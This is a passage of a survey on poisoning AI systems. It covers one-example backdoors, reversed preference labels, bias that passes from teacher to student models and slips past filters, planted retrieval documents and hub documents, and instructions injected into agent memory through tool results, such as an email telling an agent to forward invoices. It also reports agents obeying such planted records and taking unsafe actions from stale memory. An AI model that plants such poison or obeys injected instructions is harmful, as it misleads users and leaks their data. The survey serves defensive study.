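The attacker still needs only one example, but its required length grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. With τ = 0.1 and R = C = 1, the poisoned example must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean example when there are 1,000 clean examples, and about 10,000 times as long when there are 100,000. The exception is a direction in which the clean data have no component, such as a pixel that is black in every image. Then τ is 0, any length above 1/√C is enough regardless of n, and the linear model gives exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as it would have without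 the poison.

The proof for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, applies the same idea across several layers. Peinemann and colleagues bound how much each layer can change the lengths of examples and the angles between them, and show that the poisoned example stays separate enough from the clean ones if the layers are wide. The required length of the poisoned example again depends on the size of the training set. The result covers networks without bias terms, the constants that many networks add at each unit, and assumes that training changes the initial weights by only a limited amount.

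In experiments on image and tabular classification, one poisoned example was enough to make the models give the attacker's label to every test input with the trigger. The poisoned example could often be much smaller than the theory requires. On a spam-detection dataset and the image dataset CIFAR-10, it was no larger than the largest clean example.

Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether filters would notice the poisoned example, so their proof applies to training that accepts it unchanged. A simple limit on length would block the very long examples that the theory calls for, but it would miss poisoned examples of normal length. The results do not show whether a more sophisticated filter would catch those. The result also does not carry over directly to language models, because a document's writer cannot freely set the length of the vectors that a model computes from it. Honest mistakes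 can also produce outliers that distort a linear model as a poisoned example would, such as a value made 1,000 times too large by a misplaced decimal point.

### When clean data dilute an error

Backdoors are only one kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects a model's general quality. They compared models trained on partly corrupted text with matching clean models and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly follows

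Δ ≈ k ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share of the training text and k and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Here the share matters, so more clean text reduces the damage.

The exponent a determines how much it helps to clean the data. In a standard smooth model, a is 2, because a small share ε moves the weights in proportion to ε, and near a minimum the loss grows with the square of that movement. Halder and colleagues measured non-integer exponents and proved that a smooth model of this kind cannot produce them.

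Their explanation relies on rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. Suppose the learner cuts off extreme values at a threshold T. This discards some genuine information and causes an error of order T^(−u). A higher threshold keeps more of that information but increases the influence of the corrupted data, which is of order εT^v. The constants u and v describe how fast each effect changes. The two errors balance when T = ε^(−1/(u+v)), and the loss then rises as

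Δ ∝ ε^(2u/(u+v))

This exponent is always below 2. In a version that the researchers solve exactly, it also depends on the amount of data. For one choice of how common extreme values are (q = 4 in their notation), the exponent is 1.5 if data are plentiful and about 0.67 if the number of dimensions grows along with the data. Removing 90% of the corrupted text would reduce the damage by a factor of about 32 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, compared with 100 in the smooth model. The link to real language models is still a hypothesis, which Halder and colleagues base on the suggestion that limited training time has the same effect as the threshold.

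Clean examples rarely contradict a backdoor, which may explain why the number of examples matters for backdoors while the share matters for general quality. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, adding more clean text provides no examples of what should follow it. The unused direction in the one-example proof is an exact case, and in the experiments by Sun and colleagues the clean examples never included the poisoned task. If this explanation is right, an honest error about an obscure product is more likely to persist in a model than an error about a famous event, which many correct documents describe. None of these experiments tested honest errors directly.

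### Preference labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with *preference pairs*, in which a rater marks the better of two responses. Developers often train a *reward model* on these pairs and use it to score the assistant's responses during training. An error in the labels can therefore affect the score of every response.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs after reversing some of the labels. To choose which labels to reverse, they identified internal features of a reward model associated with safe or unsafe responses, then selected the pairs in which the preferred response was most clearly the safer one. The table shows the models' safety scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

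| Labels reversed | 1-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 0.5%, selected | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 5%, selected | 71.8 | 75.1 |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 93.9 |

Half a percent is only about 510 pairs. Scores for general conversation stayed close to 90 after the selected reversals, so a test of overall quality would not have revealed the fault. Shi and colleagues did not train assistants with these reward models, so the effect on an assistant's behaviour is unknown.

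Occasional mistakes by raters, like random reversals, probably do little harm to safety, but raters who all misread the same guideline would make errors in one direction, much like the selected reversals. Systematic reward faults occur without an attacker too, as in OpenAI's goblin case. The selection method can also help clean the data. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores, the reward models' scores rose to 94.2 and 96.5.

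Theoretical work suggests that changing a model's overall behaviour takes many corrupted labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who adds invented preference pairs to steer a model towards a chosen way of responding. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), this analysis implies that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

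Yang, Xu and Lai study reversed labels instead. They consider direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model. In their simplified version of DPO, reversing one label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, where β is a training setting that scales the effect of each comparison. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants. Training settles on those weights only if the shifts cancel g, so the attacker must reverse at least

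|g| / (2β)

labels. If |g| is 100 and β is 0.1, that is at least 500. For a fixed target, g usually grows with the dataset because the loss is a sum over all the pairs. These clean pairs contradict the attacker's target, unlike clean text that never contains a trigger. The 0.5% in Shi and colleagues' experiment does not settle whether share or number matters for reward models, since they used only one size of dataset.

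### Training on a single reward example

A single reward example can have a large effect if it is the only one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) introduced the extreme case of training a model on one problem throughout. Each new attempt at the problem receives its own score, so one problem produces many changes to the weights.

The follow-up study *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem designed to combine several subjects worked better than any single natural one, and the method outperformed training on larger datasets. A reward example can therefore affect reasoning in subjects other than its own.

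The studies concern useful examples, so they don't show that a wrong one would spread as widely. *One Sample to Rule Them All* describes reinforcement learning as unleashing reasoning ability, which suggests that the models already had much of the skill. Teaching a model something false may be harder. In ordinary training, a faulty example is also only one of many.

### Faults that pass from a teacher model to its students

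Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by an existing model, the teacher. A fault in the teacher can then reach students that never saw the original corrupted example. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a bias planted with as few as 25 poisoned examples grew stronger as it passed to student models.

A teacher model can pass on a bias even through text that does not mention the subject of that bias. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instructed a teacher model to favour a particular subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to about 52,000 general prompts. They then removed every answer that appeared to refer to the subject. The remaining answers were ones such as "59°" in response to a request for a temperature conversion. Student models trained on these answers often named the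 subject when asked for their favourite religion or country, whereas students trained on clean answers almost never did.

In earlier experiments on this effect, known as *subliminal learning*, the bias largely failed to pass between different model families, but Draganov and colleagues transferred it from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A shared teacher model can therefore give models from different providers the same fault.

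The researchers also tested whether filtering the data could stop the transfer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the favoured subject after training on Gemma's answers. As a comparison, they removed 10% of the answers at random.

| Treatment of the training data | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% removed | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Filtered by a model that knew the attack | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
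| Every answer paraphrased | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

The filtering model received a full description of the attack and the favoured subject but flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A similar filter caught every poisoned example in a conventional dataset with an obvious trigger word. Paraphrasing helped more, especially for Stalin, but most of the bias usually remained. None of the 11 training-data defences the researchers tried stopped the attack consistently. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned answers removed only the bias towards Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini, and the other three subjects still came up in 34% to 56% of answers.

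These results come from an unfavourable case, because every answer in the main datasets came from the biased teacher. In a smaller test, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. Mixing in answers from other sources should therefore weaken an inherited bias, if those sources do not share it.

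Tests of the finished student model can reveal what filters miss. When Draganov and colleagues questioned biased models directly, a judging model flagged a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method was much less effective when the bias appeared only after a trigger. A successful test also does not show which training examples caused the bias. Because those examples look harmless, a developer would need their *provenance*, the record of where each one came from, to trace the bias back to the teacher and find other models trained on its output.

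## Experiments on retrieval documents

Accurate training text can dilute a bad training example but not a false document in a knowledge base. To cause an error, the document only has to outrank a handful of others in a search and then influence the model's answer more than the other results do.

### Two conditions for a wrong answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions a planted document must meet. Under the *retrieval condition*, the document must be among the k passages the search returns for the question. Under the *generation condition*, the model must give the false answer after reading it. These conditions correspond to the retrieval and adoption factors in the exposure chain.

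Ranking highly is not enough for a document to mislead the model. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, documents written only to rank highly always reached the top five results, but the model gave the false answer to just 3% of questions. Documents written only to argue for the false answer reached the top five 48% of the time, and the model gave the false answer to 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, documents of this second kind reached the top five 99% of the time, and the model gave the false answer to every question. An honest mistake in a document on the right subject may therefore need no special wording to rank highly.

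In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets, picked a wrong answer to each question and planted five documents for it in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Google's PaLM 2 model gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. However, the search also returned five passages per question, and nearly all of them were planted, so the model usually had no correct document to compare them with. When the researchers retrieved more than five passages, the prompt included more genuine ones and the attack's success rate fell.

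### One false document instead of five

A single bad upload is a more realistic starting point for a fleet. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) repeated the attack on 100 questions from each of two datasets, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same kind of large document collection. The table shows how many of the model's responses contained the attacker's wrong answer.

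| Planted passages per question | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 64 |
| Five | 96 | 92 |

These counts overstate the damage, because an answer can mention a false claim while rejecting it. A second model judged that 35 and 42 of the answers in the one-passage tests endorsed the claim, and it was uncertain about 9 more on HotpotQA. Using a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, offered little protection. On HotpotQA, 57 of its answers contained the false claim with one planted passage, and 95 did with five.

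Dahal and Xiong then removed planted passages from the prompts without replacing them. In almost every successful case, including all 96 on HotpotQA with five passages, a single planted passage was enough to produce the wrong answer. The other four probably helped mainly by pushing genuine passages out of the prompt.

The researchers also planted passages designed to mislead the model only when combined with a genuine document. Of 311 attempts, 27 produced the intended wrong answer, but only 7 of those needed both documents. With the larger model, none did. Errors that arise only from a combination would be harder to trace, so their rarity here is encouraging, although accidental contradictions between company documents may have different effects.

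When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the number of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

### ToxicRAG

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that uses only one document per question. In one example, a user asks who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise, but the planted document gives Hugh Grant, who played another part in the film, as a correction, and the model repeats it. Because the document acknowledges Greg Wise as the old answer, a model that also reads a correct cast list may treat the list as outdated.

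The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three datasets on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A judging model counted an attack as successful only if the answer adopted the false claim.

| Dataset | Genuine passages in the store | Planted share of the store | Questions with a planted document in the top five | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 44–47% | 100% | 86–91% |
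| HotpotQA | 200 | 33% | 100% | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 1.1% | 66% | 61–63% |

The stores were tiny because Lu and colleagues kept only the passages that the datasets link to the chosen questions. On Natural Questions, nearly half the store was false. The retrieval figures also count any planted document, including one written for a different question. On MS MARCO, where planted documents were scarce, the search step did more to limit the attack, since the models gave the false answer to almost as many questions as had any planted document in the top five results.

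The success rates also varied between tests. A separate comparison of four embedding models included one combination with the same listed settings as the main test. There, Llama 3 gave the false answer to 71% of the questions from Natural Questions and 70% of those from HotpotQA, compared with 88% and 80% in the main test. The researchers had not fixed the selection of questions across runs. Across all four embedding models and three datasets, the rate ranged from 54% to 79%.

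A small store can distort the results in either direction. A planted document competes with fewer others in the search, which helps the attack. But the correct passage is also easier to find, as *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) notes about small test collections in general. In a large store, the search may retrieve the false passage without the correct one. When Lu and colleagues limited the older PoisonedRAG attack to one document per question, it succeeded on 22–46% of questions in the two smallest stores. That range includes the 35% and 42% that Dahal and Xiong found in much larger collections, so store size may matter little when someone has written a document to fit a known question. The two studies used different embedding models and mostly different language models, so this comparison is rough.

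Real systems also process documents before storing them. *Confundo* (2026) reports that splitting long documents into passages can break up planted text and make it harder to retrieve, an effect that didn't appear in earlier tests because they used very short documents. Even slight rephrasing could halve an attack's effectiveness. Accidental errors don't depend on exact wording, so splitting and rephrasing may do less to stop them.

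### When the model has reason to doubt the document

Many company document stores hold several documents on the same subject, most of them correct. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how much one false passage matters in that situation. She chose questions about common misconceptions that a model could answer correctly without documents, then gave the model three passages and counted how often it answered wrongly.

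| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Replacing one of three genuine passages with a false one caused only about three more wrong answers per model. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance. The high error rate without any false passage is more surprising. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically retrieved Wikipedia passages contained noise or incomplete evidence, which would mean merely unhelpful documents can also lead a model away from an answer it knows.

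The result looks much milder than those of the planting experiments, but the conditions were easier for the models. They could already answer the questions correctly, and they were prompted to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted. The false passages were plausible explanations that nobody had optimised for search.

More recent models notice some false documents but often miss plausible ones. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote documents arguing for a wrong answer to each of 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They also used two existing collections of false documents.

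In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict between the document and the model's own knowledge. The models usually adopted the document's answer, except in one of the existing collections, where the false claims were more obvious. GPT-5.4 and Claude relied on their own knowledge more often than the other models. In more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones.

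Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted the conflict in their reasoning considerably more often than in the explanation they gave users with the answer. An operator who logs the reasoning could therefore catch some false documents that users were not warned about.

Luo and colleagues did not place a correct document beside the false one, so a model could notice the error only from its own knowledge. When a model looks up a company's internal facts, it usually has no correct document for comparison either, and it has no knowledge of its own to draw on. It may recognise a false claim about a common medicine, but it cannot tell that last year's price list is out of date unless another document or a date shows this.

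### Why some documents appear in many searches

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the target questions. A success rate of 60% means that the attack works on 60% of attempts at the chosen question, so the effect on a fleet depends on how often users ask that question. If it makes up one in 10,000 queries, the document corrupts 0.006% of all answers. The effect may not extend to similar questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its simplest planted document corrupted the answer to one question, while a different question on the same subject was still answered correctly.

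A *hub* can affect far more queries because the search returns it for many unrelated ones. To find hubs, an operator can run a sample of queries and count how often each document appears in the top k. Suppose that a help centre has six documents, and the search returns two for each query (k = 2):

| Query about | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Refund policy | Welcome page |
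| Passwords | Password guide | Welcome page |
| Deliveries | Delivery times | Refund policy |
| Invoices | Welcome page | Invoice guide |
| Opening hours | Welcome page | Holiday calendar |

The welcome page appears four times, the refund policy twice and each of the other documents once. The counts must add up to 10, the number of queries times k, so the more often a hub appears, the fewer places are left for other documents. An error in the password guide can affect one of these five queries, while an error on the welcome page can affect four.

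Hubs arise from the geometry of embeddings. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed that documents near the centre of the data tend to become hubs, and that the effect grows with the number of dimensions. For a simple case, suppose that each of the d numbers in every document and query vector comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared distance between a document x and a query is then

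|x|² + d

where |x| is the document's distance from the centre. A document closer to the centre is therefore closer, on average, to every query.

In three dimensions, this advantage matters little, because most queries have some documents right beside them. In 100 dimensions, no document is close to a typical query. A typical document is about 10 units from the centre and 14 from a query. A document two standard deviations closer to the centre, at about 8.6, is only 13 from a typical query. That one-unit difference is large, because a document's distances to different queries have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. It makes the central document far more likely to rank in the top five of 10,000, since only extreme cases rank that high.

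Radovanović and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 10,000 random points. They measured the skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows when a few points have very high counts. It rose from 0.1 in three dimensions to 19.2 in 100. When they compared points by the cosine of the angle between them, the effect disappeared for this type of random data but was present in real text, with a skewness of 8.8 in a collection of 2,000 film reviews. Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centre of a cluster. A company's hubs may therefore be its most generic documents on each subject, such as an overview of all its insurance policies.

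How strongly hubs dominate depends on the embedding method. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 web passages and 6,980 queries, each returning ten results. With one common method of turning a passage into a single vector, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in the results. At least 30% had to be absent, because there were only 69,800 places to fill, but about 2,550 passages filled all of them, an average of roughly 27 places each. An error in one of these passages could therefore affect many queries.

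### Natural hubs and planted hubs

A deliberately built hub can appear for many more queries than a natural one. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) tested searches that match text captions to images. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, while an image the researchers altered ranked first for 21,136 out of about 25,000. Natural hubs are also partly relevant. In another dataset, one could appear for up to 100 queries, of which about 28 were on its subject. An attacker can adjust an image in fine detail, but text offers less freedom, because changing a word changes the embedding in a larger step and may make the passage unreadable.

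Habler, Narajala and colleagues write in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) that hubs appear in the results for 20–50% of queries or more, compared with 2–5% for normal documents. The figure for normal documents can apply only to small stores. If each search returns ten documents, an average of 2% implies a store of 500. In a store of a million documents, the average is 0.001%, so a document can be an extreme hub even if it appears in the results for far fewer than 20% of queries.

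A hub must still meet the generation condition. Zou and colleagues tested texts made of random characters, designed in an earlier study to be retrieved for many unrelated questions. These were among the top five results almost every time but produced the chosen wrong answer for only 1% to 3% of questions. A hub about refunds is similarly unlikely to change an answer about passwords. A hub does more harm if its error is relevant to many questions, such as a wrong support number or a false statement that a product has been discontinued.

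A hub that rarely changes an answer can still affect many answers in total. Suppose a hub appears for 20% of queries and changes 1% of the answers for which it appears. Its reach is 0.2% of all answers, over 30 times that of the document that corrupts 60% of answers to a question asked once in 10,000 queries.

A hub can also do damage without containing anything false, by displacing useful documents from the search results. Root (2026) examined this effect in agent memory in a master's thesis, *Hub-based memory poisoning*. The attacker in the study cannot insert records directly and does not know what users will ask later. The attack takes conversations already in the memory and selects those closest to the hubs, where many unrelated queries retrieve their results. Root found that the agent then retrieved the selected conversations for a wide range of later questions, lost relevant context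 and gave worse answers. Fact-checking each record could miss this problem, since every record might be accurate. An operator would have a better chance of finding it by counting how often the agent retrieves each record.

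## Experiments on agent memory: planted records and honest mistakes

A false document in a knowledge base usually stays as its author wrote it, but an agent or its software often rewrites a memory record before storing it. An agent that acts on the record may also store a new one about what it did. Recent experiments therefore follow a record over a series of tasks. Some start with a record that an attacker plants, and others with one that goes wrong without an attack.

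### Following one planted record

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) assembled 155 series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and ran them on agents with five open-source memory systems. Each task is a separate session, after which the memory system updates its store. The researchers attack in only one session, normally the first, by appending a malicious instruction to the result of one tool call, such as the text of an email the agent has opened.

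In the researchers' example, an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that stores the claim as a preference might forward every later invoice.

The benchmark measures each stage separately:

- *Insertion* succeeds if the store contains the instruction after the session, whether word for word, reworded or in part.
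- *Retrieval* succeeds if the memory system returns any of that content for a later task.
- *Persistence* means that the system retrieves the record it originally wrote.
- *Propagation* means that it retrieves a later record that has picked up the instruction, for example because the agent obeyed it and then stored an account of the task.

Two further measures describe what the agent does. *Behavioural reach* (BR) counts runs, and *task-level behavioural reach* (BRT) counts tasks:

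BR = runs in which the agent pursues the attacker's goal in at least one later task / all runs

BRT = later tasks in which it does so / all later tasks

Suppose an agent completes ten runs with ten later tasks each, and in five of them it forwards one invoice. BR is then 50% and BRT is 5%. BRT resembles an entry's reach in a fleet, except that a single agent does the tasks one after another.

The table shows the results for the 93 series that stay within one kind of work. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers had not tuned the instruction to any memory system.

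| Memory system | Main form of memory | Insertion | Retrieval | BR | BRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 46% | 21% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past sessions | 98% | 86% | 39% | 20% |
| Letta | Layers, including a core that stays in context | 99% | 65% | 17% | 15% |
| Graphiti | Graph of relations between entities | 98% | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 15% | 8% |

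The attacker's goal was thus met at least once in up to 45.7% of runs, and on up to 21% of later tasks.

### Why the memory systems differ

BRT is the rate at which the agent retrieved the instruction multiplied by the share of those retrievals after which it obeyed. That share was almost the same in four of the systems, at 23% to 24%, so the differences in BRT between those four come almost entirely from how often they retrieved the instruction.

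A-MEM searches its notes on past sessions, and Memora can follow a link from a fact back to its source session, so both often return the attacker's text. Graphiti also stores the text, but its search returns short statements about relations. In one banking run, the instruction was stored word for word but did not appear in the search results. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts before storing anything, which probably explains why it lost the instruction in 39% of runs. When agents did retrieve the instruction from Mem0, they also obeyed it less often, in 14% of cases.

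With Letta, planted records affected few runs but many tasks. Agents in the affected runs pursued the attacker's goal in about nine out of ten later tasks, compared with three out of ten for Graphiti, if we assume that all runs were equally long. The runs varied in length, so these figures are only a rough guide. The high rate fits Letta's design, because a record that enters the core memory is present in every session.

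These comparisons are between complete products, which also differ in how much text they retrieve. They do not isolate the effect of any one design choice.

The researchers then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instruction, based on how well it worked on practice tasks with each memory system. The rewritten versions affected up to 71% of runs with A-MEM and up to 46% of later tasks with Letta. With Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of retrievals after which the agent obeyed the instruction rose from 24% to 64%.

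Tuned instructions often had more effect later than at first. With A-MEM, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 19% of the sessions in which it first read the instruction and in 44% of later tasks. A security test that measures only the agent's immediate reaction would underestimate the danger.

Propagation makes the instruction harder to remove, because deleting the original record doesn't delete the later records that contain the instruction. With A-MEM and the untuned instruction, 40% of the retrievals that contained the instruction included at least one of these later records, and 8% contained it only in later records. Tuning the instruction raised the 40% to 63%.

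### How much the conditions matter

The attack was much weaker when the agent's memory was already well filled. In 31 further series, the agent began with a memory of about 50 ordinary conversations and then worked on a mixture of tasks. BRT was between 0 and 5.3%, because the planted record had to compete with many others. Letta had been one of the most affected systems, but in these series none of its tasks were affected, possibly because existing memories influenced what it promoted to its core memory. With Memora, the agent still pursued the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of runs. An operator who samples a few tasks from each agent could easily miss an attack that affects so few tasks, even when it occurs in nearly half the runs.

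In mixed series of up to 60 tasks without the earlier conversations, the effect declined in four of the systems as the series went on, but it stayed at about 15% of tasks in Letta.

How the agent itself behaves also makes a large difference. Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, and ran it on two agents that used the same language model. Malicious content entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of attempts and HERMES's in 67%. Once stored, it influenced a related request in a later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. The overall success rate, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results, was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

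HERMES has a looser policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it condenses conversations into memory sooner. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison, although the same behavior helps with long projects. They compared only two agents, so their results do not show how much each difference contributes to the risk of poisoning.

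OpenClaw and HERMES differed most on false statements that look like ordinary facts, which OpenClaw stored in 8% of attempts and HERMES in 65%. In one example, a document on network administration describes re-entering login details at an attacker's address as the standard way to stay connected.

Researchers have also questioned whether attackers could get the access to memory that earlier attacks need. AgentPoison requires direct write access to the memory store. MINJA (2025) requires only ordinary queries to an agent, which stores them and later retrieves them for someone else. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) calls both requirements impractical, because an outsider would need the user's credentials to talk to a personal assistant. The attack in that paper arrives by email instead. Across five agents and four language models, the agents stored about 98%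 of the planted messages and acted on about 60%.

The objection to MINJA is strong for a personal assistant but weaker for a fleet. If many customers use an assistant with a shared writable memory, each already has the access MINJA requires.

High success rates may still not carry over to real stores, where planted records compete with other records and the memory system may rewrite them. The filled memories in MemoryDojo show how much this competition matters. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieval success averaged 93.1% when the text of four attacks was put directly into the store and 77.9% after the memory system had processed it.

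### When one user's convention misleads another

A shared memory can produce wrong answers even if every user is honest and every record was right for the user it came from. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this *unintentional cross-user contamination*.

In their example, a user asks a hospital agent to count last year's patients, and the agent correctly answers 0. A second user makes the same request but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The correct answer is then 2, and the agent stores the exchange. A third user, who means the calendar year, makes the same request without explanation. The agent applies the second user's definition and answers 2.

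The researchers distinguish three kinds of contamination. *Semantic* contamination changes the meaning of a term, as in this example. *Transformation* contamination changes how the agent processes data, for instance by rounding costs to whole numbers. *Procedural* contamination changes the steps of a task. In one case, a user agrees that messages with links are mostly automated and that the agent should leave them out of a count. The agent later leaves them out for another user, who wants to rank colleagues by all their messages.

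The team wrote 34 conventions of this kind for agents that worked with two hospital databases and a Slack workspace. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks and ran every pair three times, using the older model GPT-4o. They also tested whether it would help to have a language model rewrite each record before storage to remove personal preferences, local definitions and one-off procedures. If the model could not separate these from the useful content, the system stored nothing.

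| Shared memory | Contaminated results, records stored as they were | Contaminated results, records cleaned first |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital database | 60% | 41% |
| eICU hospital database | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

The researchers chose later tasks related to the convention and kept only those the agent solved without it, so these percentages, like those in the retrieval experiments, are not base rates.

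Cleaning worked well in Slack because the shared memory there consisted of conversation. The hospital agent's records also contained program code from earlier answers, which the cleaning step did not fully sanitise. A rounding function or date filter could remain after the cleaning step removed the sentence explaining it, and the agent copied that code into the next answer.

Cleaning helped less when the agent followed the old code more closely. It reduced transformation contamination from 67% to 7% on eICU, but only from 69% to 47% on MIMIC-III, where more than half the queries combine three or more tables. New code is harder to write for such queries, so the agent relied more on what it had stored. Procedural contamination on MIMIC-III barely fell, from 44% to 41%, because a procedure shapes the whole program and there is no single line to remove.

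Users would have trouble noticing many of these errors. A missing answer at least shows that something is wrong, but a patient count of 2 looks as credible as a count of 0. Before cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. On MIMIC-III, the more complex code often broke, and 41% of failures produced no answer.

### Records that were true when the agent stored them

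A record can also be right for everyone at first and become wrong when something changes. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how one such record can affect a coding agent. They ran the same 150 tasks with the relevant record correct, corrupted or removed, and kept everything else the same.

In one example, the agent's memory lists a code branch as unprotected, although the project's rules now forbid overwriting it. An agent that relies on this record tries to force its changes onto the branch. If it had current information, it would submit them for review instead.

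| Record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the bad record prevented most of the unsafe actions but did little to help the agent complete its tasks, because it still lacked the information it needed. An operator who quarantines a suspect record in a shared memory should expect the same pattern. The tasks in this test centred on that record, so removing a less important one would disrupt less work.

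Prompting the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh its information helped only a little. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent did so in 105 of 150 cases. Across all 150, it reached a correct and safe outcome in 42% and took an unsafe action in 15.3%.

Their own system, StateWise, looks for the records on which a proposed action depends. Let P(T, S) be the action that the agent proposes for task T with retrieved records S. A record r is *decision-critical* if

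P(T, S with r changed or removed) ≠ P(T, S)

StateWise checks such records against the current workspace or asks the developer about them. It then corrects them in the store and has the agent plan again. In tests that started from corrupted records, this produced correct and safe outcomes in 93.3% of cases and no unsafe actions. The developer's answers were simulated. Each test also contained only one deliberate error, so a real store with several conflicting records could be harder to repair.

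Correcting the record also helped with later tasks. In 32 series of four tasks, the agent completed 92.7% of the second to fourth tasks correctly and safely after StateWise repaired the record. When the corrupted record stayed in place, the agent completed 1%.

To see whether such failures occur in practice, Peng and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. A language model proposed 60 cases where an agent had relied on outdated information with visible consequences, and 40 remained after a check of the cited passages and their order. These are candidate cases, mostly from one family of agents, and can't show how often agents in general fail this way.

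### Why experienced agents miss a change

An agent with no memory of a task may do better than one that has done it before. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar lists a meeting's participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in "guests". The agent first completed a task successfully on one version, then received a similar task either on the same version or, without notice, on the other.

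The services accepted outdated requests without returning an error. If the agent filled in "attendees" after the change, the calendar ignored the field and stored a meeting without attendees.

The researchers tested six models. In one set of experiments, the documentation was incomplete: it might state that priority is a number from 1 to 4 without explaining which end is highest. The agents then succeeded in

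- 63% of tasks without earlier experience;
- 100% with experience of the current version;
- 23% with experience of the other version.

Agents without experience relied on common conventions, which were often right, while agents with outdated experience always used the old meaning on their first attempt.

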